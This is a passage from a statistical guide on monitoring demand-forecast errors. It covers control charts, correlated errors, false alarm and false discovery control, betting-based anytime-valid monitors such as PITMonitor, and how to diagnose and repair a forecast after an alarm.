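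Overlapping errors can make the limits on a Shewhart chart too narrow. Many charting programs estimate the standard deviation from the average gap between neighbouring points, and overlapping errors change slowly, so the estimate is too low. If the program estimates 10 when the true value is 20, it draws limits at ±30 instead of ±60, and about 13% of errors fall outside them even when nothing is wrong.

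A model of the wrong form can leave correlation in one-step errors too. If high weeks tend to follow high weeks and the planner forecasts a fixed 100, the errors will come in runs. The table shows how this affects the exponentially weighted chart, with g = 0.1 and limits at 2.7 standard deviations, if the planner calculates the limits as though the errors were independent.

| Errors | Correlation at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 weeks | Weeks outside the limits when nothing has changed |
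|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0, 0, 0 | 0.7% |
| One-step, exponential smoothing with a = 0.2 | −0.10, −0.08, −0.06 | almost none |
| One-step, mildly correlated demand | 0.30, 0.09, 0.03 | 4% |
| One-step, strongly correlated demand | 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 | 14% |
| Overlapping four-week totals | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 15% |

An alarm in the third or fourth row is not completely false, because although demand has not shifted, the errors are partly predictable and a better model exists. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding 0.6 times the last error to each forecast would reduce the standard deviation of the errors by a fifth. The analyst should therefore test the trial-period errors for correlation before drawing limits. The Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations at several time lags, is a common choice. Mild correlation is hard to confirm, since with a year of weekly errors,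 chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.28 in either direction.

Han and colleagues measured how overlap between forecasts affects a monitor's false alarms. They made a new forecast of the next 96 steps at every step, so neighbouring forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. The monitor compared each error score with earlier ones and had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that every ordering of the scores was equally likely. In a simulation where the scoring used the true model, it raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

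Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in that simulation. On five public datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, the same thinning cut the share of sequences with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%. Some of this fall was inevitable, because a monitor that checks one score in 96 has fewer chances to raise an alarm of any kind.

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) lists thinning, which it calls down-sampling, as one of three remedies for correlation. The other two are to chart the errors of an exponentially smoothed forecast instead of the data, which works if the smoothing matches the correlation in the data, and to fit a time-series model and chart its errors. A planner can also keep all the errors and widen the control limits to fit their actual correlation.

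Thinning weakens the check less than it seems to, because a total over several weeks contains more evidence of a shift. In the running example, the smoothed forecast for weeks 21 to 24 is 60 units too low in total, and the four-week error has a standard deviation of 24. That error has a 31% chance of falling outside three-standard-deviation limits, compared with 11% for the four one-step errors checked one by one. But the planner has to wait until the end of week 24 for the result, and if the shift comes halfway through a four-week block, the first total will be much weaker evidence.

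The best chart depends on how the data are correlated. Larsen and colleagues warn that the usual average run lengths are wrong for correlated data, and they describe a 2017 comparison on three processes. The cusum did best when each value depended on the previous one, the exponentially weighted chart when it depended on the previous random shock, and the Shewhart chart when it depended on both. In another 2017 study, the cusum was the best of these three charts on the one-step errors of a neural network.

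### A test that learns from a training period

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the forecast is sound. The test used by Grundy and colleagues has about a 5% chance of ever raising one, however long the monitoring lasts. It needs only the forecast errors, so it works with any forecasting method, including expert judgement.

In the first phase the analyst collects m errors from a period without changes, and calculates their mean and their standard deviation s. In the second phase, after k new errors, the analyst calculates

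Q(k) = sum of the k new errors − k × mean training error

D(k) = the largest difference, in either direction, between Q(k) and any earlier value of Q, including Q(0) = 0

An alarm sounds when

D(k) ≥ s × c × √m × (1 + k/m)

where the constant c comes from large-sample theory and is at least 2.24 for a 5% false alarm rate. Subtracting the training mean allows for a forecast that was already slightly biased. Comparing Q(k) with all its earlier values stops a long quiet period from diluting a recent change. The test has no allowance, but its limit rises with every new error, which has a similar effect.

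The 5% guarantee makes the test slow. With a fixed forecast of 100 and 20 training weeks, the limit starts at about 105 units and rises by 5 a week, while a bias of 15 units adds 15 a week to the cumulative sum of errors. Ignoring chance variation, the alarm comes after about ten weeks, compared with three in the worked cusum. A longer training period increases the delay because the limit grows with √m. With 100 training errors, the delay is about 18 weeks.

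The test would almost never find a level shift under exponential smoothing. In the running example, the sum of the errors settles at about 75, but a limit based on 20 training weeks starts at about 111.

For changes in spread, Grundy and colleagues apply the same test to squared errors, measured around the training mean. Their printed formula omits the square in the training term. Without it, that term is always zero, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and the statistic would climb until it raised an alarm on any forecast. With the square restored, and again with 20 training weeks, a rise in the standard deviation of weekly demand from 10 to 15 would take about half a year to detect. One other paper has used the squared version, *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023), which runs a separate chart on the forecast errors of each flow.

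Products with little history don't have enough data for a training period. For these, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* points to self-starting charts. Hawkins proposed these for cusums in 1987, with one sum for the mean and one for the spread. Another option is to use the normal spread from similar products.

### How the test did in simulations

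Grundy and colleagues ran each simulated scenario 1,000 times, fitted the forecasting models to 300 observations and introduced a change 100 observations after monitoring began. They compared three versions of the test, applied to the errors of an ARMA model, to the errors of an exponential smoothing model and to the raw data with no forecast at all. All the series had a seasonal pattern:

- In the first scenario the mean jumped by 0.5 to 2.5 units, with a random component whose underlying shocks had a standard deviation of 1.
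- In the second a trend began, with a slope of at most about 0.04 units per period.
- In the third the link between successive values became stronger or weaker.

After a jump in the mean, the test on ARMA errors nearly always found the change, and much sooner than the test on raw data. When a trend began, both tests almost always found it, but the test on errors found it earlier. Changes in correlation were easier to find when the correlation grew than when it shrank, and in that scenario every version raised an alarm before the change in fewer than 7.5% of runs. Testing the errors brought these gains even though an automatic procedure chose the form of each ARMA model and may often have chosen wrongly.

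The raw-data version was a weak comparison because, without a forecast to remove the seasonal pattern, the test counts seasonal swings as random variation and sets its limits far too wide. Most planners would at least compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but the simulations did not include that option. The reported delays also cover only the runs in which an alarm sounded, which makes any method that misses the hard cases look faster than it is. The 300 training observations amount to nearly six years of weekly data, or 25 years of monthly data.

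### Christmas parcels and gallstones

Royal Mail, the British postal company, forecasts how many parcels each delivery office will handle each day, and managers use the forecasts to set staffing. Volumes rise before Christmas, on a date that varies by year and by office. Grundy and colleagues received the forecast errors for one office from July to December 2020, without the forecasts or the volumes. They trained the test on the errors from July to October and started monitoring on 1 November. Both versions of the test raised an alarm on 2 December, when the errors had become larger on average and more variable.

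The case shows that the test can run on errors alone, which is useful to a company that buys its forecasts from a supplier. It doesn't show how quickly the test detected the peak, because nobody recorded when the peak began. If the peak started with Black Friday, on 27 November, the alarm took five days, a substantial part of a season that lasts about a month.

The second case is the monthly share of A&E admissions related to gallstones at a group of English hospitals. An earlier study, which had all the data from 2010 to 2020, found that the trend changed in March 2017. Grundy and colleagues replayed the data as if it were arriving month by month. They fitted a seasonal model with a trend to the data up to 2013, used the next 36 monthly errors for training and began monitoring in 2016. The test on squared errors raised an alarm in May 2017, two months after the change, and the test on signed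 errors raised one in July, four months after the change.

The alternative was to fit a new seasonal model to the data after the change and compare it with the old one. That model would need at least two full years of data, so it could not have revealed the change before March 2019, whereas a hospital planner would want to know after two months.

The squared-error test signalled first, but the planner could not have known from it whether admissions had moved away from the forecast or had only become more erratic. The signed test resolved this two months later. With only 36 training errors, the large-sample theory behind the limits is a rough guide, so the true false alarm rate may differ from 5%. Neither test raised a false alarm in the 14 months before the change. That is reassuring, but the period is too short to confirm the rate. The 24-month delay is for only one alternative. Grundy and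 colleagues did not run an ordinary cusum on the same gallstone errors, so the case doesn't show whether their test was faster than Page's.

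## False alarms from repeated checks and many series

The gallstone case involved one series, checked monthly for about a year and a half. A retailer may check thousands of products every week for years, so even a small chance of a false alarm at each check can produce many false alarms.

Suppose a planner tests one product's forecast every week at the 5% level, and the results are independent. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. To keep that chance at 5%, the planner would have to run each weekly test at about the 0.1% level. In the running example, that widens the limits for a single error from ±20.7 to ±34.7 units. The chance of catching the 15-unit jump in its first week then falls from 30% to 3%.

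If a system checks 10,000 products and each has a false alarm about once every 100 weeks, it wrongly flags an average of about 100 products a week. If demand for the products moves together, the average stays the same but the false alarms bunch, so there might be 400 in the week of a heatwave and hardly any in the next. Reviewing 100 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, describe alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive too many alarms start to miss them, ignore them or respond late.

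The number of real alarms depends on how often demand changes. If each product's level shifts once in four years on average, about 48 of the 10,000 shift in a typical week. Even if the system detects every shift, about two thirds of its 148 weekly alarms are false.

### The average time between false alarms

Gardner chose his limits by average run length, the average time one series goes before a false alarm. Even if that average is 100 weeks, a product has about a 41% chance of a false alarm within its first year.

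Detection delay grows more slowly than the average run length. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the average evidence per observation. For normal errors with a lasting bias of d standard deviations, that evidence is d²/2. Multiplying the average run length by ten therefore adds about 2.303/(d²/2) periods to the delay, which is 2 weeks for a bias of 1.5 standard deviations and 18 weeks for a bias of 0.5. For the 10,000 products, raising the average run length from 100 weeks to 1,000 would cut false alarms from 100 a week to 10 and delay the detection of large shifts by only about two weeks.

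This arithmetic assumes that the bias lasts, but under exponential smoothing the bias fades. In the running example, the sum of the errors levels off at 75 units, about nine times the normal MAD. If the planner raised the limit for Brown's signal above nine to reduce false alarms, the signal would usually miss the jump, however long the planner waited.

### The share of flags that are false

A manager with a list of flagged products may care more about how many of them are worth a look. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Krönert and colleagues describe. It starts from p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

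target rate × k / m

The analyst then finds the last product in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that product and every one before it. Suppose four of ten products have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.018 and 0.035, and the other six have p-values above 0.1. For a target of 10%, the first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags four products. Holding every product to the strictest limit, 0.01, would flag only two.

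The p-values come from a forecast distribution. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, calculate each p-value as twice the smaller of u and 1 − u, where u is the outcome's PIT value. The error of +21.0 in week 21 has a PIT value of 0.977 and so a p-value of 0.046. In a list of 10,000 products with a target of 10%, a product flagged alone would need a p-value of 0.00001, or an error of about 47 units in the running example. If 100 products were flagged together, the limit would be 0.001, or about 35 units. It isn't possible to get such small p-values from 100 past errors without an assumption about the shape of the tails. Krönert and colleagues, who rank each new value against past ones, need at least 999 past values for a window of 100 tests and a 10% target, which is 19 years of weekly history.

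The procedure above needs all the p-values at once, which suits a weekly review of many products. For one series over time, each decision has to be made before the later p-values exist. Online rules handle this with an error allowance. Each test uses up a little of it, and each alarm restores some. Rebjock and colleagues point out that this works badly when changes are rare. While no alarm sounds, the p-value limits for raising one shrink towards zero, until even an extreme error would go unnoticed (alpha-death). They avoid this by giving older decisions steadily less weight, which keeps the limit above a fixed minimum. The rule then controls the share of false alarms among recent alarms instead of among all alarms since monitoring began.

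*Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) compares its own online rule with two others, LORD++ and LOND, on New York taxi passenger counts from July 2014 to January 2015. In periods already marked as unusual, its rule raised 201 flags, LORD++ raised 178 and LOND raised 137. These counts leave out flags in ordinary periods, so they measure only detection.

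*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any method with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If nothing has changed and the planner waits for the first alarm, every detection in that alarm is false, even if it comes after 10,000 weeks.

They simulated monitoring 100 series for 400 periods, stopping at the first report. An existing method that holds the false discovery rate at 5% in any one period chosen in advance still produced a false report in 91% of runs when no series had changed. When 50 of the series shifted at period 101, an average of 62% of the flags in the first report were false. Checking every period and acting on the first flag has the same problem as the weekly 5% test.

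Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring. A planner who will accept a 5% false discovery rate over 400 periods sets the method's rate to 0.05/400. They compared three rules on the same 100 series, with shifts of half a standard deviation:

| Rule | Chance of any false flag in 400 periods without changes | Periods to find 80% of 10 changed series | Periods to find 80% of 50 changed series |
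|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no allowance for the number of series | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| The same charts with limits 100 times higher | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Limits that fall as more series qualify | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Each chart in the first row has an average run length of at least 8,000 periods, but with 100 such charts, the first false alarm can come much sooner. The method in the last row applies the Benjamini–Hochberg idea to running totals of evidence. It recovers much of the lost detection speed, especially when many series change at once, but it allows more false flags when the list also contains many true ones.

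### Detections and false alarms on past changes

An analyst with a record of past changes can set the limits from that record instead of relying on theory. The analyst runs the monitor over the record with a range of limits and, for each limit, calculates the share of changes it caught and the share of ordinary periods in which it raised an alarm. Plotting one share against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Empirical calibration of time series monitoring methods using receiver operating characteristic curves*, Cohen, Garman and Gorr (2009) proposed this as an alternative to average run lengths from simulated data.

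Cohen and colleagues compared Brown's and Trigg's signals on crime counts by police patrol district in two cities. Each signal has constants to choose as well as a limit, so they compared the best results each could reach over all its settings. At their best, the two signals reduced to the same simple method. It beat three benchmark methods under most conditions, and the worst performer was a benchmark commonly used in practice. At least for these data, the choice of constants seems to matter more than the long-debated choice between Brown's and Trigg's signals.

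The table illustrates such a curve for the single-error chart from the running example. It gives the chance of catching the 15-unit jump within ten weeks, assuming the errors are independent.

| Limits | False alarms per week, 10,000 products | Jump caught within ten weeks | Caught by random alarms at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±32 | 27 | 14% | 3% |
| ±27 | 100 | 31% | 10% |
| ±20.7 | 500 | 72% | 40% |

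The last column follows a suggestion in *Using Labeled Data to Evaluate Change Detectors in a Multivariate Streaming Environment* (Kim, Marzban and colleagues, 2008). A monitor that ignores the data and raises alarms at random will detect some changes by chance, and it will detect more if the window for counting a detection is longer. A detection rate of 40% within ten weeks is therefore no better than chance if the monitor also raises false alarms in 5% of weeks.

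The best row depends on the costs of false alarms and missed shifts. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 to review and 48 products shift each week. If a shift missed for ten weeks costs $150, limits of ±27 are the cheapest of the three. If it costs $500, limits of ±20.7 are the cheapest, even though they produce 500 false alarms a week.

Most companies, though, can handle only the low false alarm rates at the extreme left of the curve, because a rate of just 1% means 100 reviews a week. *ROC-based model estimation for forecasting large changes in demand* (2015) therefore fits a forecasting model by choosing the parameters that give the best detection within a set range of false alarm rates, for managers who will act on only a small percentage of their products.

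Kim and colleagues also show that theoretical limits can give the wrong false alarm rate when neighbouring observations are correlated. They compared the average of the latest 4 observations with that of the previous 16, using a limit that should give a false alarm 10% of the time. The actual rate was 28% at a correlation of 0.5, 54% at 0.9, and under 2% at −0.5.

Labelled records depend on someone deciding which past movements were real changes, and they seldom contain many. Kim and colleagues had 5,002 camera images but only 19 events to detect, so a single event moved the detection rate by about 5 percentage points. An alarm ten weeks after a change is also hard to classify, because it could be a late detection or a false alarm after a missed change.

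### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Anytime-valid monitoring lets a planner check every week indefinitely with a fixed chance of ever raising a false alarm. Grundy and colleagues' test has a similar aim but relies on large-sample theory. The anytime-valid methods are newer and use a betting argument, which Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) explain for central-bank forecasts in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*.

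The planner starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each week against the claim that nothing has changed. Before seeing the outcome, the planner sets a payoff for every possible result. The payoffs must average no more than 1 per unit staked if the claim is true. If the claim implies that errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, a fair bet on a positive error could pay 1.5 for a positive error and 0.5 for a negative one.

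The planner bets all the money each week, so the amount held is the product of the payoffs so far. After the six errors from week 21, five positive and one negative, the amount is 1.5⁵ × 0.5 = 3.8. After the run of eight positive errors in the earlier example, it would be 25.6. As long as nothing has changed, the expected amount next week is never more than the current amount. Statisticians call such a product a test martingale.

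Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever grows large by luck. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit, stops on reaching 20, and has probability p of getting there. The bettor then finishes with at least 20p units on average. In a fair game that average can't exceed the 1 unit staked, so p is at most 1 in 20. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so a planner who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

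With 10,000 products, this means at most 500 false alarms on average over the whole life of the system. Charts with an average run length of 100 weeks would reach that total in five weeks. However, the response is slower, particularly after a long quiet period in which the bets have lost money. For planners who would accept occasional false alarms to get a faster response, *E-detectors* (2022) describes a related construction with a guaranteed average run length. Its evidence may grow with time even when nothing has changed, and raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α periods.

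Forecasts for several weeks ahead need an adjustment because their errors overlap, so successive bets are no longer fair. Grob and colleagues split the bets into separate chains, one for each week of the horizon h, and average the highest amount each chain has reached. The alarm level then rises by a factor of 2.718 × ln(h), from 20 to about 75 for forecasts four weeks ahead and about 135 for twelve periods ahead. In betting tests of inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, calibration failed in distinct episodes, such as the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic surge in the euro area.

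### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, turns the argument into a monitor for any model that produces a forecast distribution. PITMonitor takes these steps after each outcome:

1. Calculate the PIT value, the outcome's position in its forecast distribution.
2. Rank it among all the PIT values so far. If nothing has changed, the newest of t values is equally likely to hold any of the t places.
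3. Turn the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with a little randomness to spread it evenly within its place.
4. Look up the payoff e for that p. The payoffs come from a histogram of earlier p values in 100 bins, so the bins that have filled up most pay best.
5. Update the total and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.

The histogram starts with one imaginary value in each of its 100 bins. After 400 real values, a bin that holds nine of them scores 100 × 10/500 = 2, and an empty bin scores 0.2. The scores average 1 as long as p is spread evenly. If recent PIT values have shifted, p falls more often in certain bins, and the scores for those bins rise.

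Nobody knows when a change will start, so PITMonitor places a new bet in every period. The total M follows the recursion

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1/(t(t + 1)))

and starts at zero. The amounts added are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1 over all time, so the planner never stakes more than one unit in total and Ville's inequality still applies. The bet that starts in week 21 has a stake of only 1/462. On its own, it would have to grow 9,240-fold to reach 20, although money left from earlier bets usually shortens the climb.

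Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The comparison used detectors from a standard software library at their default settings. These are the results for PITMonitor and two of the better rivals:

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay, sudden change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, local change | Local changes detected |
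|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 96.2% |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 99.1% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 52.5% |

PITMonitor's false alarm rate was within its 5% guarantee, and it eventually detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. But ADWIN, which compares recent averages with older ones, had fewer false alarms and detected the change faster in every case. Farran defends PITMonitor by arguing that ADWIN's guarantee covers only one window of data at a time, so its false alarms could build up on a longer stream. Four of the seven methods compared with PITMonitor raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, including Page–Hinkley, a relative of Page's cumulative sum, at 99.6%. These high rates mostly reflect untuned settings, but many users run software at its defaults.

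PITMonitor is weaker at detecting a change that affects only some of the forecasts. In the local scenario, the change began in part of the input range and spread in stages, and PITMonitor's average alarm came in the last quarter of the period after the change began. A demand model that started to fail only in promotion weeks would be similarly hard to detect.

A long stable history also slows detection, because the histogram takes longer to reflect a change. As new PIT values join the record that later ones are ranked against, the signal weakens. For a product forecast weekly, even the 77-observation delay is about a year and a half. PITMonitor would probably miss the jump in week 21, since exponential smoothing removes most of the bias within ten weeks. It is better suited to hourly data and to models that don't adjust to recent errors.

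PITMonitor also raises no alarm about a model that is wrong in a stable way, because it tests only whether the distribution of PIT values changes. If 90% intervals have contained only 70% of outcomes from the first day, nothing has changed, and the total should stay low. An improvement, however, can trigger an alarm. A planner who uses PITMonitor therefore still needs a coverage check. Grob and colleagues' tests check whether the forecasts are calibrated, so they can catch a fault present from the start.

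### Alarms on every real stream

Ville's inequality holds only if the bets are fair. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested whether they are fair on real forecast errors. They corrected the 96-step forecasts of three large pretrained models with a filter that learned from each new set of errors. A betting monitor ranked the size of the filter's latest error against the previous 250 and raised an alarm when its capital reached 20 units, which gives a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm. An alarm was meant to signal a change in conditions, and it made the filter learn faster for the next 50 steps.

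On independent synthetic values, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real datasets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, while the guarantee would allow alarms in about 7.

These 135 runs provide less evidence than 135 independent runs would, because they replay the same five datasets with different models, settings and random numbers. Han and Qu also don't claim that conditions in those datasets were stable, so some of the alarms may have been correct. Their control test is more convincing. They ran the complete system on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise, and it raised 33 to 42 false alarms in each of 60 runs.

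The cause is dependence between the errors. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.3 and nothing has changed. After a positive error, the next is positive about 60% of the time, so a bet that pays 1.5 if it is positive and 0.5 if it is not pays 1.10 on average. A monitor that learns which bets have been paying will find such patterns and treat the profit from correlation as evidence of change.

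In their follow-up study, Han and colleagues looked for the sources of dependence. One is the overlap between multi-step forecasts, described in the previous section. Another is a model that has not yet converged. In the drift-free runs, the filter's estimate of the noise took time to converge, and the error scores rose slowly as it did, so each new score ranked above most of the earlier ones. When the researchers held that estimate fixed, alarms occurred in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs. With a longer warm-up, there were none.

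The remaining source of the alarms is the data. The pretrained models' errors, with no filter, triggered the alarm in all 45 runs. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors didn't help either. Han and Qu found that these raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a limit of 100,000.

The false alarms made the forecasts worse because the system acted on them automatically. Midway through the weather data, the filter briefly became unstable. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the faster learning they triggered never wore off. At the worst step, the squared error was 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. Over the whole test, the average squared error for one pretrained model rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. For the other two models, the errors grew so large that the researchers stopped all six runs.

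Han and Qu traced the failure to one part of the response, which quadrupled the uncertainty in the filter's settings and made it adjust too much after the next errors. The failure also occurred only when all 96 outcomes arrived immediately after each forecast, which cannot happen in live use. When the outcomes arrived 96 steps late, none of the nine runs broke down, but the monitored filter still had larger errors than the unmonitored one with all three models. On synthetic data with real shifts, the monitored filter also adapted more slowly in all three runs and finished with roughly four times the unmonitored filter's error.

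The useful part of the system was the filter, which shrank or skipped extreme errors before learning from them and needed no guarantee to do so. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the outcomes in one dataset with isolated spikes, average error rose by 332% without this step and by 15% with it.

### Running the monitor on unchanged data

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who relies on such a guarantee also report how many alarms the deployed monitor raises on clean data, over as long a period as it will run. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which applies a betting monitor to a different kind of model, does something close to this by presenting its false alarm rates as measurements on unchanged streams instead of a proven limit.

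A planner can simulate years of demand with a constant mean, a constant spread and the same week-to-week correlation as the real product. The simulated demand has to pass through the whole system, including the forecasting method's weekly updates, the real starting values and any automatic resets. Feeding independent errors into the monitor tests only the monitor's code. Han and Qu's system passed that test, then failed the test of the whole system.

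Shuffling the real errors is not a reliable way to set limits, because it removes the correlation that causes the extra false alarms. When Kim and colleagues tried it, the shuffled data always gave a false alarm rate close to the intended 10%, even when the true rate was 54%. Shuffling long blocks of consecutive weeks would keep most of the correlation.

If a monitor raises no alarms in 60 independent runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs.

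The planner can also measure the false alarm rate on real history. With 10,000 products and 20 quiet weeks there are 200,000 weekly checks, and a team that can review 20 false alarms a week would set the limit so that the signal exceeded it 400 times over that period. But if each product shifts once in four years, those weeks contain about 960 real shifts. Many of the 400 alarms would then be correct, and the limit would be higher than necessary. Simulated demand has no hidden shifts, but its correlation and extreme weeks are only as realistic as the planner makes them. Using both methods gives two estimates of the false alarm rate, and a large gap between them is worth explaining before the monitor goes live.

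## What to do when an alarm sounds

Brown's signal passes its limit in week 24 of the running example, and the planner has to find out why. The alarm shows only that recent errors have been larger, or more often in one direction, than expected from a forecast that is in control. The cause could be a wrong record, a one-off order, a lasting rise in demand or chance. Each calls for a different response, and the wrong response can make the forecast worse.

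### Finding the cause

The planner should check the data first, because the check is quick and a wrong record distorts every later step. The planner should compare the record with the original orders, confirm the units, and see whether other products from the same depot went wrong in the same week. If the product sold out, recorded sales understate the change in demand. After checking the data, the planner has to rely on outside information and the next few forecast errors. The table shows the usual pattern for a forecast made by exponential smoothing.

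| Cause | Errors in the following weeks | Other evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Small, opposite in sign to the first | Original orders disagree with the system | Correct the record and rerun the forecast |
| One-off event | Small, opposite in sign to the first | One large order, a storm, a promotion | Leave the model alone |
| Lasting shift | Same sign, shrinking | A customer gained or lost | Reset the level |
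| Level that moves more often than before | Runs of one sign, then of the other | Frequent changes of customers or prices | Re-estimate the parameters |
| Wider spread | Larger in both directions, averaging near zero | Fewer but bigger orders | Widen the intervals |
| New trend or season | Same sign, not shrinking, or back at the same time each year | Steady growth in customers | Re-specify the model |

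A planner can't tell a one-off event from a lasting shift from a single error, but later weeks can show which it was. Suppose this product has had ten one-off orders for every lasting shift, so after week 21 the odds are 10 to 1 against a shift. Mean demand returns to 100 after a one-off order but stays at 115 after a shift, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Actual demand of 112 in week 22 is about twice as probable under a shift, which cuts the odds to 5 to 1 against. Demand of 125 in week 23 is 14 times as probable under a shift, so the odds become nearly 3 to 1 in favour. After a shift, a typical week multiplies the odds in its favour by about three. This calculation assumes that the planner knows both means, so in practice the evidence builds more slowly. A phone call to the customer may settle the question within minutes.

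Averaging the signed errors over several weeks distinguishes a bias from a change in spread. If the standard deviation of demand has risen to 15, the errors over eight weeks will average zero, give or take about 5.

### Making the repair

When a wrong sales record is corrected, the forecast also has to be rerun from that week. After the clerk entered 9 units instead of 108, correcting only the sales history would leave the forecast at 81.8, while rerunning the week with the correct figure raises it to 101.6.

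When a genuine one-off order sets off the alarm, the sales record is correct, but exponential smoothing still uses the order to update the estimated level. An extra 50 units raises the next forecast by 10. The planner can keep the order in the sales record but leave it out of the smoothing, for example by using the forecast in place of that week's demand in the calculation.

For a lasting shift, the quickest repair is to restart the forecast at the average demand since the change. In weeks 21 to 24 that average is 116.5, while the smoothed forecast has reached only 109.3. If the mean is now 115, smoothing alone would under-forecast by a further 28 units in total before catching up, while the reset would over-forecast by about 8. But if the alarm is false and the mean is still 100, the reset forecast would start 16.5 units too high and over-forecast by 82 units in total, compared with 46 without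 the reset. A reset is therefore worth making only when there is evidence of a shift besides the errors themselves.

Restarting at the average is the same as smoothing with constants of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in the four weeks after the change. The forecaster can return to the usual constant of 0.2 in week 25, when the next weight in the average would also be 1/5.

Re-estimating the parameters suits a product whose level has started to move more often, because a larger smoothing constant follows the level more closely. Gardner (2006) cites a comparison on 261 telecommunications series in which choosing the parameters again at every forecast worked better than choosing them once at the start or setting them arbitrarily. After a single jump, re-estimation can make the forecasts worse. A search over data from both sides of the jump will favour a large constant, because it would have adapted to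 the jump quickly, and the forecast will then follow ordinary noise for as long as the constant stays high. With a constant of 0.5, the variance of the one-step errors is 133 instead of 111.

If only the spread of demand has changed, the forecast itself needs no correction. When the standard deviation of demand rises from 10 to 15, the 90% interval should widen from ±17.3 to ±26. A running MAD makes this adjustment automatically, but a planner who uses a fixed error estimate has to replace it. The safety stock also has to rise.

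### Resetting the monitor

After a repair, the monitoring statistic still contains the errors of the old forecast. Suppose the planner corrects the forecast to 115 after week 24 but leaves Brown's sum at 46.4. The new errors average zero, so the sum stays near 46. As the MAD returns to 8.4, the signal settles around 5.5. It would be above its limit of 4.83 in more than 60% of weeks, even though the forecast is now correct.

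Keeping the old sum also hides a change in the other direction. If the new customer leaves and demand falls back to 100, the errors add up to about −75. If the sum started from zero, the signal would fall far below its lower limit. Starting from +46, the sum settles near −29 and the signal near −3.4, inside the limits.

After a level reset, the planner should set the sum and the smoothed error to zero and the MAD to its value before the shift. Starting Trigg's signal from the first new error instead would bring back its start-up fault. If the alarm came from a one-off event or a wrong record, the planner should remove that error from the statistic. If it stays in, and the errors are smoothed at 0.1, one error of 60 units raises the MAD from 8.4 to 13.6, and the sum then has to reach 66 units instead of 41 before the next alarm.

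If the planner finds no cause and doesn't change the forecast, it is better to leave the sum alone, because resetting it makes a second false alarm likely.

### Letting the signal set the smoothing constant

All this takes staff time, so a company with thousands of products may want the software to adjust automatically. In 1967 Trigg and Leach proposed using the size of Trigg's signal as the smoothing constant. The forecast then changes little while positive and negative errors balance, but moves sharply towards the latest demand when the errors all have the same sign. Infor's planning package still offers this method. In the manual section *Adaptive-response-rate single exponential smoothing (Trigg & Leach)*, the user sets only the constant that smooths the errors.

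The table shows the method applied to the six weeks after the jump. The smoothing constant for the errors is 0.2, the smoothed error starts at zero and the MAD starts at 8.4.

| Week | Demand | Forecast, constant fixed at 0.2 | Forecast, Trigg and Leach | Constant set after the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 121 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.38 |
| 22 | 112 | 104.2 | 108.1 | 0.44 |
| 23 | 125 | 105.8 | 109.8 | 0.60 |
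| 24 | 108 | 109.6 | 118.9 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 119 | 109.3 | 115.9 | 0.32 |
| 26 | 124 | 111.2 | 116.9 | 0.43 |

The adaptive forecast reaches the new level by week 24, and its errors over the six weeks add up to 39 units instead of 69. It also reacts more to chance variation. Demand in week 23 was 125, which was 10 units above the new mean by chance, and this raised the forecast by 9 units.

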